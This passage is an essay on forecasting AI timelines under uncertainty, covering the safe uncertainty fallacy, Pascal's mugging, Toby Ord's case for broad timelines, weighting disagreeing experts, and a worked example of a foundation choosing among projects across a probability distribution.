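A forecaster who doubts her method should move towards what she would believe without it, as she would with a flawed safety argument. That could mean an earlier or a later date. Yudkowsky argues that a distribution describes its owner's ignorance, so someone who knows more may reasonably be more certain. He thinks such people should also be able to make bold predictions about the near future, which others can check. Yudkowsky refused to name a median year, though he admitted that he acted like someone whose median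 was well before 2050. This makes his view hard to score, whereas Cotra published figures that others could test.

### Not knowing doesn't mean it will be fine

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander describes the mistake of concluding that something will be fine because nobody knows how it will turn out. His example is a blog post in which the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. Cowen called human extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

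Alexander couldn't find a version of this argument that worked. Cowen might mean that inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume this one won't. Alexander asks what people would say about a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, for which there are no past cases. For AI, people can choose whichever past cases suit them. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone. But by Alexander's count, human ancestors have given rise to a more intelligent species about a dozen times, and each time the new species wiped out the old one.

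Cowen might instead mean that extinction is one possibility among a hundred, so it has about a 1% chance. But the aliens could be scientists, traders, missionaries or long dead, and anyone can make the chance of a harmful story as low as they like by thinking of additional harmless ones. Maximum entropy has the same problem.

Alexander's own rule is open to the same objection. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But the aliens can't have a 50% chance each of being scientists, traders and missionaries, unless they can be several of these at once. He uses the rule mainly to argue, fairly, that anyone who gives a much lower figure is claiming to know something and should say what it is. He estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, so he too thought things would probably be fine.

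One of Cowen's arguments deserves a better answer. He said that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future. This fits the experiments in which people judged events more likely after imagining them. It is a reason to lower an estimate that someone reached after years of thinking about disaster, but it doesn't show how far to lower it or justify treating the remaining risk as zero.

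### Pascal's mugging

If strangeness can't rule out a claim, and forecasters should keep some probability for arguments they reject, it may seem that anyone can make them obey by threatening a large enough disaster. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 as Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it worth believing in God. A stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use powers from outside our universe to kill a vast number of people. Suppose his victim gives this a one-in-a-trillion chance. If he threatens 10¹⁵ people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and if she still refuses, he can threaten more people.

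Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution, but there are several well-known answers:

- **Lower the probability as the stakes rise.** Robin Hanson suggested that very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others, so the victim should think it correspondingly unlikely that she is one of them. If she divides her probability by the number of people threatened, extra zeros don't help the mugger. But if such a claim were true, she would need an extraordinary amount of evidence before she could believe it.
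- **Put a limit on value.** If no outcome can be more than a certain amount worse than another, the mugger can't raise the stakes for ever. The cost is that beyond some point, she has to regard a disaster and one a billion times larger as almost equally bad.
- **Ignore tiny probabilities.** This is how most people live, but the rule fails when small risks add up. If she ignores everything below 1 in 10,000, she will ignore a thousand independent risks of 1 in 20,000 each, though there is almost a 5% chance that at least one will happen.
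- **Consider the opposite story.** Perhaps paying the mugger will cause the deaths. If she has no reason to think either story more likely, they cancel out, as they did when Ord and his colleagues considered the danger of dropping a pencil.

None of these answers requires her to reject the mugger's claim because it sounds ridiculous. She can also ask why he is making it, as Alexander did with Neom, since a swindler would say the same thing whether or not it was true. She doesn't have to give every story a minimum probability either. At most a million incompatible stories can each have a one-in-a-million chance, and muggers can invent far more than that. Ord and his colleagues' formula for flawed arguments applies to a particular argument, and she can try to estimate the chance that the argument is wrong. The formula doesn't give every invented threat a minimum probability.

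People who worry about AI are sometimes accused of falling for this kind of mugging. Yudkowsky rejects the comparison. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he lists the idea that even a tiny chance of disaster is enough among the "crazy things" that people wrongly think he has argued. The probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are not tiny. Alexander mentions a survey by Katja Grace in which the median AI researcher seemed to put it at 5–10%. Someone could argue that those figures are far too high, but at 5% the case for precautions is the same as the case for buying insurance.

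### The argument for broad timelines

The best-known recent case for a very wide forecast interval is Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which the research group Forethought published in March 2026. Ord thinks most people who debate whether advanced AI will come soon or late should spread their probability over a long period instead of choosing one or the other.

His forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126.

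The first of Ord's two premises is that very well-informed people still disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord says that a person with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree with her see the matter more clearly than she does, although among equals they do half the time.

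The other premise is that many of these experts themselves have broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that it will happen by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also cites a 2023 summary of leading forecasts in which every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

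A single date therefore leaves out most of what these forecasters believe. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands Kokotajlo's distribution and says that he has no idea when it will happen. It could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside that range. Ord thinks this is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five. He also warns that when a named year passes without incident, people will dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

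### Are the other experts really peers?

Ord's "half the time" is right for two equally good forecasters. With ten, each would see most clearly only one time in ten, which makes a narrow forecast harder to defend. But Ord has to assume that the forecasters are about equally good, and Humbali shows how easily that assumption can go wrong. Humbali wants Yudkowsky to defer to the people Humbali happens to know and respect, and Yudkowsky asks why he shouldn't defer to a poll of everyone on Earth instead.

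Track records could show who deserves more weight, but in the 2022 tournament they didn't. This gives some support to giving the experts equal weight, because nobody has shown that one group is better.

The conclusion holds even if a forecaster trusts her own method much more than another expert's. Suppose she is 95% sure that AI will arrive by 2033, and he gives that only a 5% chance. If she treats him as an equal, she should lower her estimate to 50%. If she trusts her own method nine times as much as his, she should still lower it to 86%, which nearly triples her probability of a later date, from 5% to 14%. To keep her narrow forecast, she would have to be nearly certain that he is wrong.

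Some of the disagreement comes from wording, because Amodei, Erdil, Kokotajlo and Ord are describing slightly different things. One critic of the essay pointed out that even Ord's examples of dramatic change could happen years apart. Combining forecasts of different events makes the experts look further apart than they are. But wording can't explain all of the disagreement, because in 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and their medians differed greatly.

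The experts' broad distributions support a wide interval less than they seem to, because the experts read one another's work and may have picked up the habit of drawing similar curves. But experts' intervals are usually too narrow, so this is hardly a reason to prefer an interval narrower than theirs.

### What follows from not knowing the date

Ord warns against two ways of misusing a wide interval. Officials may take it as permission to believe whichever date in the range suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find it credible that it won't. Others may decide to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are happening, when only crude emergency measures will be left.

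Instead, Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival, when people will be least prepared, by putting more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on an early date.

If the technology arrives as late as 2035, the United States will have had at least one new president, other companies may lead the field, and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own. Ord therefore advises people to be less attached to plans that depend on today's leaders, and less willing to compromise their values to please those leaders.

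He also wants people to keep doing some work that takes years to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He assumes a new book takes about five years to have much influence. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That figure is slightly high, because a book that begins to have influence in its fifth year may need several more years of readers after that. His median forecast implies a 50% chance that it will get no more than seven additional years.

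One reader agreed with the broad distribution but thought most people should still work on short timelines, because fewer people work on the problems that would matter if AI came soon, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world like today's. The reader also argued that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. Another reader doubted that work aimed at an early arrival does little harm if AI comes late, complaining that AI companies use the possibility of an early arrival to justify pushing ahead.

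Ord accepts that work on AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. But he guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for both considerations. He has no data for this figure, and it surely varies a lot by person and project.

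### Planning for the median date

Suppose a foundation has enough money for one of three projects. An emergency plan would be ready within a year, and would be most valuable if transformative AI arrived before anyone else had prepared. A policy institute would take ten years to become useful, and a new research field would take twenty. The foundation's forecast is close to Ord's, with a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and a median a little over twelve years away. The last three columns give the benefit of each project in arbitrary units.

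| When AI arrives | Probability | Emergency plan | Policy institute | Research field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 years | 25% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 20 years | 20% | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| After 20 years | 35% | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| **Expected benefit** | | **5.2** | **4.4** | **7.0** |

If the foundation plans for the median date, it will choose the institute, which is worth 8 in that row, compared with 4 for the emergency plan and nothing for the research field. But over the whole distribution, the research field is the best of the three and the institute is the worst, even though the field would not be ready until more than seven years after the median date for AI's arrival.

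The example also helps show where Ord and the first reader disagree. If the chance of arrival within five years is 50%, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the emergency plan is worth 7.0 and the research field only 4.4. The first reader's point about transfer matters just as much. The emergency plan is worth 10 if AI comes within five years and 4 if it comes later. With the original probabilities, it would beat the research field if it were worth more than 6.25 in the later cases.

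The foundation may be able to fund more than one project. If each project would keep 70% of its benefit on half the money, splitting the budget between the emergency plan and the research field is worth 8.5, more than any single project. A large funder, or a whole community, can therefore prepare for several dates at once, while each person works on the project that suits her best.
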